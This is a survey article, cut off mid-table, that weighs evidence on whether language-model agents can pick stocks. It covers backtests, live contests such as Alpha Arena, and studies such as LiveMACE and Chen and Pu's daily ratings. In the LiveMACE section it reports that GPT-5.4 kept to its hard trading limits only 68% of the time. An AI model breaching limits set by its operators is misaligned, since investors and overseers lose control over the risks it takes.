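The biggest gap in the Chinese study is that its agents had nothing to read, which may be why they picked badly. Headlines didn't help the two models in this test, but they are only a small part of what an analyst reads, and the models had no full articles, analyst reports or company accounts. The models also traded some of the most closely watched companies in the world, while share prices usually react to news more slowly at small companies.

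Unlike a price-only test, a backtest with news can also let a strategy trade on a headline before it was published. Suppose a company reports excellent results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the US market closes, and its stock opens 4% higher the next morning. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so they would pair this headline with the 4:00 p.m. price and let the strategy buy before the jump.

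Wang measured the effect of this error with a simple rule that needs no AI. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade in 2026 when it matched headlines by date and traded at the close, but lost 6.7 when it matched them by publication time and traded at the next open. The 178 headlines that appeared after the close account for the difference. Trades on those headlines earned 103.0 basis points each under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second.

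The language-model agents didn't benefit from the same error. When they received the evening's headlines a day early, their returns were 1.4 points lower, a difference well within chance. Their orders still went through at the next open, when prices already reflected the news. Even if they could have bought at the earlier close, their decisions on the affected stocks would not have earned a clear profit. The error is therefore most likely to mislead in tests of strategies that trade on every headline.

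Language models scored the tone of news headlines better than a word list did. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, compared with 0.005 for the word list. The model's signal was weak but statistically significant. However, 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, and a trading cost of only 2.7 basis points per order would have erased the profit.

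Faster trading might earn more. For the ten companies with the most earnings news in 2026, prices moved 0.40% in the direction of the news within about an hour. An agent that bought or sold short at that point and held until the next day's close would have gained another 0.41% after costs, but this gain varied so much from one event to the next that it could be luck. Wang concludes that nothing measurable was left after the first hour, but the question is still open, at least for earnings news.

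### Before earnings and after bad news

A weekly trading test can miss skill that matters only on certain days, so in a companion study Wang tested agents just before 598 earnings announcements and just after 409 occasions when one of the 56 stocks fell at least 3% on bad news.

In the earnings test, the agent decided two trading days before the market's reaction, bought or sold short at the next open, and closed the position at the end of the reaction day. The fullest version of the agent first summarized what the market expected, then considered how similar companies' results had gone, and finally made its decision, also using data on short selling.

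Buying before every announcement earned an average of 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs, which could be luck. The average varied widely between years, with gains of 71.2 basis points in 2020 and 4.1 in 2022 and a loss of 32.6 in 2026. The agents mostly bought too. Llama bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements, and 97% of GPT-5.6 Luna's trades were purchases. For the four models that covered every announcement, the staged agent's alpha ranged from 12.6 basis points below that of always buying to 2.9 above it, and none of these differences was significant.

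The agents guessed the direction of the price reaction correctly between 47.3% and 54.5% of the time. A logistic regression, a statistical model fitted to the same numbers without any text, earned 22.1 basis points per announcement. The agent that reasoned in stages had a lower alpha than the regression in all ten comparisons, though each gap could be due to chance. Reasoning in stages instead of answering at once made little difference.

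In the bad-news test, an agent could buy the fallen stock at the next open, sell it short or do nothing, and it held any position for 20 trading days. Wang compared the results with the average of the 56 stocks, which removes the advantage of using a list of successful companies. Buying after every one of the 409 falls beat that average by 0.94%. The gain was about twice that in 2020 and much smaller in the other two years.

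With names visible, the staged version of the Gemini-based agent judged 368 of the 385 falls it assessed to be larger than the news justified, and it bought 96% of the fallen stocks. Yet 31% of the falls were followed by a further drop of at least 10% within 20 trading days. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more selective, buying 213 of the stocks when names were visible. Those stocks beat the average by 1.53%, but when names were hidden, its choices beat the average by only 0.38%.

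No agent clearly beat buying every time in either test, although some had slightly higher returns. Buying every time did poorly on the events from July 2026 onward, which fall after every model's training cutoff. Buying before each of the 75 announcements lost 0.612% on average, and buying after each of the 53 falls trailed the average stock by 0.36%. No agent made reliable profits on these events either, but there are too few of them to rule out a small amount of skill.

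### Flagship models from 2025

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark by a different Tsinghua group from the one behind the Chinese study, tested 13 models on 20 large US companies from the Dow Jones index. The models included some of the strongest of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, though newer ones have since replaced them. Instead of hiding the companies' names, the researchers used a period they considered too recent for the models to have read about, from March 3 to June 30, 2025.

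The agents traded every day for 82 trading days. They received up to five news articles per stock and could request figures such as a company's market value, dividend yield, and price-to-earnings ratio. They therefore had some of the valuation data that the Chinese study left out.

The benchmark, buying all 20 stocks in equal amounts and holding them, returned 0.4%. The researchers write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat it, but in their results eight of the 13 did, led by a version of Qwen3 with a return of 2.5%. GPT-5 returned 0.3%, and the worst model lost 2.8%. All 13 had smaller losses from peak to low than the benchmark, perhaps only because they kept some money in cash.

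The top Qwen3 model's 2-point lead over four months is poor evidence of skill at picking stocks. The lead didn't come from one lucky run, since the model's three runs typically differed by only about half a point. But all three runs traded the same four months, the simulation had no trading costs, and the researchers didn't separate stock selection from market and style exposure.

Chen and colleagues also removed information step by step, as the next table shows for two of the models.

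| | All information | Without news | Without news or company figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | +1.9% | +1.4% | +0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.2% | −1.2% | −3.4% |

They conclude that both sources are important. But the differences are small for an average of three runs. Kimi's returns in the standard setting varied by about 1.7 points from run to run, and GPT-OSS-120B's by about 3.9. Removing the news lowered Kimi's return by half a point and didn't change GPT-OSS-120B's, so this experiment doesn't contradict the result that headlines made no measurable difference in rta-bench-1. The company figures may have helped more, but the experiment is too small to tell.

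In another comparison, Kimi lost 4.6% with a list of five stocks and gained 3.2% with a list of ten. GPT-OSS-120B lost 5.7% and gained 2.5% on the same lists. Two quite different models had nearly the same results on each list, which suggests that the researchers' choice of stocks mattered more than the models' decisions.

### Twenty years instead of six months

The first published trading agents often had impressive results on a handful of famous stocks over a few months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested two of them, FinMem and FinAgent, in a backtesting system called FINSABER. FinMem stores summaries of past events for the model to consult. FinAgent also uses tools and can read price charts.

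The researchers began with the period used in earlier work, October 2022 to April 2023. The table compares FinMem's published returns with the researchers' own results from two older OpenAI models.

| Stock | Bought and held | FinMem, as first published | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% |
| Netflix | +43.1% | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% |
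| Amazon | −13.3% | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | +21.2% | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% |

All eight reruns did worse than the published results. The difference may come partly from trading costs, which the earlier studies did not fully describe, and from the choice of model. A result that changes this much between setups is not a sound basis for investing.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to cover 2004 to 2024, or as far back as each stock's data allowed. FinMem earned an average of 42% a year on Tesla and FinAgent 60%, against 38% for holding the stock. But after adjusting for risk, FinMem did about as well as holding Tesla, and FinAgent did slightly worse. On Netflix, holding the stock earned 24% a year, much more than either agent.

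Testing over 20 years doesn't remove the bias of choosing four companies already known to have succeeded. The researchers therefore had a program choose stocks at the start of each test window from the companies then in an index such as the S&P 500, including ones that later left the stock market. When the program picked five stocks at random per window, 91 in total, holding them earned an average of 6.7% a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. When it instead picked stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than holding them, at 14.0% against 9.9%. But FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for holding, so a few very large gains probably produced most of its average return.

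These experiments mainly tested when to buy and sell a given stock, not which stock to choose. Each agent traded one company at a time, and the researchers averaged the results. The closest test of stock selection used a component of FinCon, a system of cooperating language-model agents, to choose the companies. Holding the stocks it chose earned 6.9% a year, barely more than holding random stocks and less than holding stocks that had recently performed well.

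The training data for models of the GPT-4o generation covered nearly all of these 20 years, which should have inflated the agents' results. Their poor results are therefore more convincing than good ones would have been. Still, the tests used old models in early trading programs.

The market conditions that suited such agents differed between backtests. Li and colleagues found them too cautious when prices rose and too aggressive when prices fell. The agents in rta-bench-1 were also too cautious in the 2026 rally, but lost less than the market in 2022. In STOCKBENCH, all the agents trailed the benchmark in a falling market in early 2025 and beat it in the rise that followed. How much cash an agent holds seems to depend on the model and the program around it, so a good result in one kind of market is a poor guide to results in another.

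### A Chinese experiment with the opposite result

In one experiment on Chinese shares, AI selection reportedly did beat the market. 中财网's *AI多Agent协同选股实验* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, describes a research report that compared four methods of AI stock selection with an index of all Chinese A-shares over 53 months, from January 2022 to May 2026. The methods worked with "golden stocks", the shares that Chinese brokerages recommend each month. In one method, several AI agents imitated a brokerage's investment committee. According to the report, such a group of agents can reproduce the committee's collective decisions and beat the market steadily over long periods.

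The news item gives no returns and names neither the brokerage nor the models, so readers can't judge how large the advantage was or whether it could be luck. Testing four methods also makes it more likely that at least one will do well by chance.

If the agents selected from the brokerages' recommendations, human analysts had already narrowed the choice, and the agents could have beaten the whole market simply because the recommended shares did well as a group. A fairer test would compare the agents' choices with an equal investment in every share on the same monthly lists.

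All four methods favored shares with low prices relative to earnings, inflows of money and little crowding (few other investors making the same bet). Preferring cheap shares is an investment style, so some of the reported gain may have come from that style rather than from picking individual shares. The report acknowledged that the AI was better at reproducing past statistical patterns than at judging economic cycles, policy changes or industry conditions, and recommended that people review the AI's choices.

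The news item mentions no safeguard against memorization. If the models' training data ran to the end of 2025, it could have covered 48 of the 53 months. Only the selections for January to May 2026 would then be free of the problem, and five months are far too few to show that a method beats the market.

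## Live trading, where the future cannot leak

A model trading in today's market cannot have been trained on how the day ended, so live trading is the simplest protection against look-ahead leakage. Researchers don't need to hide company names and dates or trust a developer's stated training cutoff. The agents can use anything an ordinary investor knows, including what each company does.

Live tests produce little data, however. By the time one had covered as long a period as the Chinese study, developers would have replaced the models several times. It is also impossible, as Wang points out, to rerun LiveTradeBench, a 50-day live test, on the same days with a newer model. If one model trades in October and another in December, the difference between their results may just reflect the market.

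Some live tests use real money, and others use paper accounts, which follow live prices but hold no money. A third kind only records which shares a model recommends each day. In all three, the model can't use information from the future, but a paper account may still record trades at prices that a real buyer couldn't have got.

### Alpha Arena's stock contests

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, a real-money competition run by the start-up Nof1. Its stock round began on November 19, 2025. According to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025), Nof1 put up $320,000, enough to give each of eight models $10,000 in each of four contests. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

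| Contest | Special conditions |
|---|---|
| New Baseline | Market news and data, a memory, and a chance to learn from earlier trades |
| Monk Mode | Emphasis on preserving capital |
| Situational Awareness | Each model can see its rivals' results and its own rank |
| Max Leverage | High leverage in every trade |

Leverage means trading with borrowed money. At five times leverage, a 2% fall in a share costs the account 10%.

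A Bloomberg article on ThinkAdvisor reported in May 2026 that the accounts together lost about a third of their money, or more than $100,000, in the two-week contests. Only six of the 32 results were profits. Six or fewer would occur about once in 3,700 tries if each account had an even and independent chance of making money, but the accounts weren't independent. They all traded US technology stocks at the same time, and each model ran four accounts, so one badly timed bet could produce several losses.

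Trading costs are another likely cause. In the Situational Awareness contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, or about 100 a day. If the average trade was worth half the account and cost 0.05% of the amount traded, Qwen would have spent about 35% of its starting money on fees, and Grok about 4%. The actual trade sizes and fees may have been different, but an agent that trades 100 times a day needs very good predictions just to break even.

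Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said the models mistimed their trades, chose the wrong position sizes, and bought and sold too often. Azhang thinks they can find information but can't work out how much weight to give an analyst's rating or a purchase by a company insider. Azhang also has a commercial reason to say that models need a sophisticated system around them, because Nof1's business is a platform where individual investors build trading agents.

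Given identical instructions, the models built quite different portfolios. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini sometimes bet on falling ones, and Qwen used a lot of leverage. Even when two models chose the same share, their reasons could differ. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation for buying Nvidia, read out on the podcast Limitless, was that the price pattern suggested a breakout, with a target of $189. GPT-5.1's reason for holding Nvidia was that AI companies in general would stay strong.

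The hosts also reported that Grok 4.20 came first in all four contests. Its best account grew to $16,656, a gain of 67% in two weeks. The older Grok 4 did worst. The contests ran at the same time and in the same stocks, so Grok 4.20 could have won all four with a single good idea. If the contests had been independent and the eight models equally good, one model would win all four only about once in 512 tries.

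An earlier Alpha Arena round, in cryptocurrencies, showed how quickly such a lead can disappear. Ross (2025) noted in *Zero alpha* that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money by October 27, 2025. Ross simulated random trading in the same assets, with similar leverage, and found that it matched the best model's gain about 10% of the time. When the round ended on November 3, Qwen had $12,231 and DeepSeek $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four models had lost between 42% and 59%. Qwen won that round but did badly in the stock round a few weeks later.

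### What two weeks can show

A short calculation explains why Grok's victory is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an account holds a few technology shares and has a volatility of 40% a year. Over two weeks, or ten trading days, luck typically moves it by:

40% × √(10 / 252) ≈ 8%

Here 252 is the number of trading days in a year. If the trader is extremely good and adds 10 percentage points a year by choosing the right shares, that skill adds 0.4 points over ten days, a twentieth of the typical effect of luck.

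By the usual rule of two standard errors, it would take (2 × 40 / 10)² = 64 years to show that the skill is real. Subtracting the market's movements shortens this, to 16 years if it halves the volatility to 20%. Leverage doesn't help, because it multiplies skill and luck equally.

People also focus on a contest's most extreme result. Among 32 independent accounts with no skill, the luckiest would on average finish about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If one standard deviation is 8%, that is a lead of 17 points without leverage and about 100 points with six times leverage. Grok's best account finished about 100 points above the average account. How easily luck could explain this depends on how much leverage Grok used and how much of the gap came from the fees its rivals paid.

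The AI blog Flat Circle counted 11 such arenas, covering various markets. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Luck would produce a profitable model in most arenas even if none of the models had skill, so the median is more informative than the top of the leaderboard.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog, thinks the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with private research and better order execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, pointed out that people who find a profitable agent have good reason to keep it secret, so public contests may understate what is possible.

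In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing another season in which the models would have web search and more time to think. On November 27, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) still described the arena as a two-season experiment, which suggests that results from the new season had not yet appeared.

### Five weeks of American and Chinese shares

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in two stock markets from October 1 to November 7, 2025. In the US, the models could trade Nasdaq-100 stocks every hour. In China, they traded stocks of the 50 large companies in Shanghai's SSE-50 index once a day. They had to find their own information using tools for prices, web searches and financial news.

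The next table gives each model's return and how much luck would typically move it. The second figure comes from the reported volatility and the number of trading days, 28 in the US and 22 in China. All figures are percentages.

| Model | US return | US luck | Chinese return | Chinese luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.6 | 8.5 | +1.3 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | +8.4 | 8.7 | −1.2 | 3.0 |
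| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.1 | 7.3 | +0.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | +1.6 | 9.5 | −3.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.4 | 11.1 | −3.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1 | 7.4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| *Index or index fund* | +1.9 | 5.7 | +1.7 | 3.8 |

Three models beat the Nasdaq-100 fund, and none beat the SSE-50. MiniMax-M2 beat the fund by 7.7 points. Luck matters somewhat less in that comparison, because most market movements affect both the model's portfolio and the fund. If their daily returns had a correlation of 0.8, luck would typically move the gap by 5.2 points, so the lead would be about 1.5 standard errors. The luckiest of six unskilled models would do nearly as well.

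Fan and colleagues conclude that AI strategies beat the market more easily in highly liquid markets than in "policy-driven" ones such as China's. Five weeks of trading in each market is too short a period to support that conclusion. All six models were also more volatile than the Nasdaq-100 fund, so they probably held fewer stocks or riskier ones. The researchers didn't subtract the returns that came from those choices.

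The test may not have been entirely live either. The paper describes tools that return prices and news up to the "current simulated time", which suggests the system can replay past days. MiniMax released M2 only in late October 2025, weeks after the first trading day, so at least that model's early trades were probably made in a replay. The models would have learned little about such recent days in training, but a web search during a replay could still return a page written or edited after the simulated date.

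Two episodes show how much a short record can depend on a single decision. On October 10, DeepSeek's agent found news that President Trump had threatened "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods. It cut its technology shares from about 99% of the account to 70%, bought PepsiCo and a utility, and kept 17.3% in cash. The Nasdaq fell more than 3% that day, and avoiding part of the fall helped put DeepSeek near the top. In China, the same model had made a defensive move into coal and bank shares after reading a report about a "structural slow bull" market. It then missed a strong rise on October 24 and fell behind the index.

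### Daily recommendations from chatbots

*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) reports a more informative live test. The researchers asked several chatbots for stock portfolios every day and recorded the answers before anyone knew the outcome, as researchers at Peking University did with daily forecasts. The portfolios earned no statistically significant abnormal returns, whether they were bought and held or actively managed by the models.

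The researchers compared each stock with companies of similar size, price rise over the past year, and ratio of book value (the company's worth according to its accounts) to market value. A fast-rising chipmaker therefore had to beat other large, expensive, fast-rising companies. The comparison serves the same purpose as Zhu and colleagues' nine traits.

According to a summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, data collection began in August 2025, and the models included ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Over six months, the stocks they recommended beat the S&P 500 by 1.75 percentage points, a statistically significant lead. Compared with similar companies, the stocks were ahead by 0.64 points, which could easily be luck.

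When free to choose, the models also picked shares with an average beta of 1.6. If the market rises 5% in six months, a portfolio with that beta should gain about 8%, 3 points more than the index, even if the shares were picked without skill. Since the comparison groups don't match companies by beta, even the remaining 0.64 points may partly come from taking more market risk.

The recommendations were also similar. On average, semiconductor companies made up 41% of a portfolio. ChatGPT 5.0 named about 20 stocks but put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia, while Gemini's median portfolio had only four or five stocks. The chosen companies had received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. The researchers concluded that media attention itself was a major driver of the choices, although famous companies also tend to be large and successful. Portfolios that ChatGPT managed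 over time became even more concentrated, according to ThinkAdvisor's *chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026).

This may be a disadvantage of letting models see company names. A chatbot that knows every name seems to return to the companies it has read about most. Those are also the companies followed by the most analysts, so their share prices are least likely to leave out relevant information. Without names, agents in the Chinese study couldn't favor Nvidia's Chinese equivalents for being famous.

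### Accounts that other investors can copy

Alejandro Lopez-Lira, the University of Florida professor who co-wrote *The Memorization Problem*, founded AI Finance Labs. In June 2025, *A professor testing ChatGPT's, DeepSeek's and Grok's stock-picking skills* (Maidan, 2025) described him as impressed by what chatbots could do in the stock market. AI Finance Labs publishes model-run portfolios on Autopilot, a service that lets people copy other investors' trades. By July 2026, nearly 52,000 investors had put about $200 million into seven such portfolios, according to *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026).

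The Claude portfolio started in March 2026 with $50,000. By August 4 it had gained 19.0%, against 12.2% for the S&P 500, and by September 4 its gain had reached 31.1%. The platform reported these returns. The account grew by about 10% in that last month, so a comparison made a month earlier or later can look very different. An earlier BeInCrypto article, *Grok Outpaces Claude AI in Stock Trading With 60% Profit*, reported that the Claude portfolio was behind the S&P 500 and that a Grok portfolio was up 51.6% over nine months.

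Suppose the Claude portfolio's return relative to the index has a volatility of 20% a year. Luck would then typically move that relative return by about 13 percentage points over five months, nearly twice the portfolio's 6.8-point lead in August.

The DeepSeek portfolio has a longer record. It began in February 2025 and in May 2026 reported a total gain of 76%, compared with 27% for the S&P 500. If both figures cover about 15 months, the portfolio ended up worth 39% more than the same sum invested in the index. On the same assumption about volatility, that lead is roughly 1.5 standard errors, about what the luckiest of seven portfolios would achieve. A strong preference for technology shares could also explain the lead if those shares did well over the period. Applying Carlin and colleagues' comparison to the portfolio's published trades would test this.

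Even if a portfolio clearly succeeds, the model might not be the reason. BeInCrypto says that the Claude and Grok portfolios run without human override, but Sikder reports that Lopez-Lira's team set the Claude portfolio's strategy and risk limits, controlled the investment process, and used Claude for research and ideas. If Sikder is right, the results can show whether the team and Claude invest well together, but not how much Claude contributed, because the team has no matching account run without it.

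The comparison site Finder also runs live portfolios with seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Finder's *Who Let the Bots Out?* (2026) reports that the portfolios fell in September 2026. Judging the chatbots' stock picking would again require comparing their portfolios with similar shares over the same month.

### How agents behave in live markets

Live tests can reveal an agent's habits sooner than its skill, because it makes many decisions in a month but has only one final return. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed five models trading in simulated accounts from April 13 to May 13, 2026. The models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, could trade 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies every four hours. The study tested them in several versions, including ones with a large set of tools, a lasting memory or explicit trading rules.

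The rankings by return changed often. Pairs of models swapped places 19 to 29 times during the month, depending on the version. Five models form ten pairs, so the average pair swapped about two to three times. Rankings by how well the models used their tools, memory or rules were much steadier, with zero to eight swaps. Grok 4.20 earned the most of the models tested with the large set of tools, although it had the lowest score for using them. DeepSeek-V3.2 earned the most in the version with trading rules.

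Good returns and keeping to the rules didn't always go together either. In the version with rules, GPT-5.4 gained 5.7% and DeepSeek 5.8%, but GPT-5.4 passed the check of its hard trading limits only 68% of the time. An investor who saw only a month of returns would not know that. A lasting memory seemed to raise Grok's return by 2.9 points and lower Qwen's by 6.5, but differences of that size could easily be chance, given how often the rankings changed.

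Two other live tests did not involve choosing among companies, so they are evidence only of how agents act when they trade by themselves. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) announced a study of leading models as independent currency traders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two groups of cryptocurrency agents that users had set up on the researchers' own platforms. The first group consisted of 3,505 accounts with real money, all run by the same Qwen model. The second had several hundred agents, most of them trading with simulated money.

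The agents often acted alike. In the first group, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. If many investors gave their money to the same model, they could push up the price of whatever it chose and then struggle to sell at that price, a problem that no small contest would reveal.

Details of the program around the model also had a large effect. The second group's agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was missing from the list. The Chinese study's agents also found shares by requesting ranked lists, so the length of a list may have influenced what they bought. The cryptocurrency agents also tended to trade just after sharp price moves, but on average those trades gained nothing over the next four hours. They did not adjust their leverage for risk either,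 typically using five times in both the calmest and the most volatile markets.

Chance differences in timing could turn a gain into a loss. Barton and colleagues ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, the first agent lost $88 while the other gained $21. In another, one gained $17 and the other lost $38.

The researchers also gave three models the same recorded situations several times and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the choices, which stayed close to chance. The trading "personalities" observers saw in Alpha Arena may therefore be partly random. Each model had only one account per contest, so nobody can tell how differently it would have traded on a second attempt.

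## Forecasts from web search, filings and news

The strongest evidence that a language model can pick stocks comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026), a study by two researchers at Peking University. Starting in April 2025, they had a model search the web and rate about 1,000 US companies every trading day. By January 2026, a portfolio of the 20 shares it rated highest each day had gained about 50%, while the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies, had gained 26%.

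### Rating a thousand companies overnight

After the market closed, the researchers entered the same prompt for every company on the chat website of "a leading US-based AI model", which they don't name. They always used its latest version, with web search turned on. They supplied no news or data, so the model decided what to search for and read.

The prompt had ten parts. The model first had to find the share's last closing price and summarize recent events, which showed whether it was working from the right data. It then chose between buying, waiting and selling, predicted prices and earnings, and judged the mood on the social network X. It also rated the share from −5 to +5 for periods from one day to one year.

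A fixed rule bought the 20 shares with the highest one-day ratings at the next morning's opening auction, weighted them by market value, and held them until the following morning. The model made the forecasts but didn't choose position sizes, how much cash to hold or when to trade, so mistakes in those choices couldn't affect the result. Such mistakes may have hurt the agents in the Tsinghua study.

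The models also couldn't have relied on memorized results, because the researchers collected every rating before the market opened. Nobody can repeat this live test exactly, partly because the web pages available on a given night in 2025 have since changed.

The ratings were fairly stable. The researchers asked for ratings of 30 companies roughly 350 times each. They split the answers for each company and day into two random halves, and the average ratings of the two halves had a correlation of 0.94. The main test used only one answer per company per day, and these single answers had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the averages. Averaging several answers might therefore have produced better forecasts.

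### How much of the gain was alpha

Chen and Pu adjusted the portfolio's return for its exposure to six factors (the market, company size, valuation, profitability, investment and momentum). They report that the remaining return, called alpha, was 0.184% a day, which would be about 46% a year if it continued. Its t-value, the estimate divided by its standard error, was 2.46.

The paper's tables give different figures for the same portfolio, an alpha of 0.334% and a t-value of 2.96 over 158 days. The average daily return in those tables would have compounded to about 75%, so the lower alpha fits the 50% gain better. The tables and the 50% gain probably come from different versions of the data. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the researchers say they keep updating their results online.

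Both t-values exceed the usual significance threshold of about 2. But researchers have tested so many ways of predicting returns that some will pass it by luck. Chen and Pu cite Harvey, Liu and Zhu, who called for a stricter standard in a 2016 paper. That standard is usually taken to be a t-value of 3, and neither figure reaches it. The ratings for the next week and month also produced positive alphas, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of horizon. But those portfolios held many of the same shares over the same months, so they add little independent evidence.

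The estimate of market exposure is a bigger problem. The portfolio's beta was only about 0.3, which Chen and Pu interpret as a preference for defensive shares. But it most often held Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft, which are not defensive. The 100 lowest-rated shares also had a beta of only 0.41, although large US companies should have a beta of about 1 on average.

A mismatch in timing probably explains this. The portfolio's daily return ran from one market open to the next, whereas the standard factors run from close to close. If the market rises overnight, the gain counts toward one day's portfolio return but the next day's market return, so the regression misses much of the connection between the portfolio and the market.

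Underestimating beta inflates the estimated alpha when the market is rising. The index gained about 0.15% a day in this period. If the portfolio's true beta was 1, the estimate was 0.7 too low, and the researchers subtracted about 0.10 percentage points a day too little (0.7 × 0.15), which is more than half of the 0.184% alpha.

A direct comparison with the index gives a similar result. A 50% gain against the index's 26% is a lead of about 0.11% a day. The reported t-value implies a standard error of 0.075%, so the lead is about 1.5 standard errors. This estimate is rough because matching the hours properly would also change the standard error. Chen and Pu could settle the question by measuring the factors from one market opening to the next.

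The six factors also leave out industries. Most of the 20 shares with the highest average ratings were in companies that make chips or run, build, equip or power data centers. If investors' enthusiasm for AI lifted these shares together, their shared gain would count as stock picking. Carlin and colleagues' chatbots also favored semiconductor shares during part of this period, and their picks did not significantly outperform similar companies.

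The portfolio was less diversified than its 20 holdings suggest. The largest company in the data was worth about $5 trillion, 330 times as much as the median company. The portfolio held Nvidia on 61% of days and Microsoft on 54%, and when it held both, they probably made up a large part of its value. Giving all 20 holdings equal weight would show whether the smaller companies also did well.

Trading costs are a lesser concern. The rule replaced 57% of the companies on an average day. The gap between buying and selling prices averaged 1.6 basis points, small compared with an alpha of 18.4. At 5 basis points per trade, the minimum in Wang's US tests, replacing 57% of the money every day would cost 5.7 basis points, or nearly a third of the alpha. The share of the money replaced was probably lower than 57%, because the biggest companies tended to stay in the portfolio.

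### Whether the model found only winners

Across all the companies, the correlation between a share's one-day rating and its next return was 0.00. The model appeared to have skill only at the top of the ranking, and alpha fell to about zero by around the hundredth place. The 20 lowest-rated shares had an alpha of −0.129% a day, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Chen and Pu suggest that good news is easier to recognize than bad news. A company with strong earnings or a big new contract gets consistent coverage, whereas a struggling company emphasizes whatever is going well, and some investors on social media urge others to buy its cheap shares. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

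The lowest-rated shares ended the period near where they had started, far behind the index. Their alpha is hard to distinguish from zero partly because the estimate is so imprecise that a true alpha of −0.3% a day would also fit the data.

If the model were equally good at finding winners and losers, the alphas of the two groups would cancel out, adding up to zero. In the tables they add up to 0.205% (0.334 − 0.129). The published t-values imply a standard error of about 0.17 for that sum, which puts it 1.2 standard errors from zero. The model may have been better at finding winners, but nine months of data is not enough to establish that.

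### Other tests of reading the news

*DatedGPT* avoids the memory problem by a different route. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes language models trained without text from after a chosen date. The researchers had such models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They then estimated this equation:

r(i,t+1) = a(i) + d(t) + b × s(i,t) + e(i,t+1)

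Here s is +1 for a good headline, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a bad one, and r is the share's return on the next day. a and d remove each company's average return and each day's market-wide movement, and e is the unexplained remainder. A positive b means that shares did better after better headlines. The researchers found a positive and significant b, which memory of later events can't explain.

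Wang's US agents, by contrast, earned about as much without headlines as with them. Both results can be right, because an effect that shows up clearly over tens of thousands of headlines may still be too small or too brief to help an agent that trades once a week and pays trading costs.

The way researchers prompt a model may also affect how well it forecasts. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a live test in which simple conversational prompts gave inconsistent returns and accuracy barely better than chance. Prompts that guided the model's reasoning step by step did better. The researchers conclude that models can beat the market, but recommend using them alongside human investors. Chen and Pu's ten-part prompt was also highly structured, which may partly explain their result.

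*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* warns that any advantage may also shrink as more investors use AI and prices adjust. Dehkordi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that return predictors become less profitable after researchers publish them. The months after January 2026 would therefore be a more informative test of Chen and Pu's method than the nine months they first reported.

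### Investor's Last Exam

A model that can pick good shares should also be able to do an analyst's work, such as reading company accounts and forecasting sales. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on such work, using 86 assignments designed by professional investors. The models included some of the strongest of fall 2026, all newer than those in the Tsinghua study.

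The agents worked from a frozen archive of 3.43 million document versions, including company reports, earnings calls, analyst estimates and news. Each version is marked with the time it became available, and the agents' tools could open only those available before an assignment's cutoff. Each agent had two hours per assignment.

Experts wrote a scoring guide for each assignment. A program checked the numerical answers, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the test, graded the written reasoning. With a different model as judge, Astra still came first, but only 0.2 points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

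The next table shows each model's overall score, its score on forecasting and modeling assignments, and the credit it earned for predictions that could be checked against actual results. All scores are out of 100. The last column gives the return from a trading simulation based on the models' forecasts.

| Model | Overall | Forecasting and modeling | Accuracy of forecasts | Market trading | Simulated return |
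|---|---|---|---|---|---|
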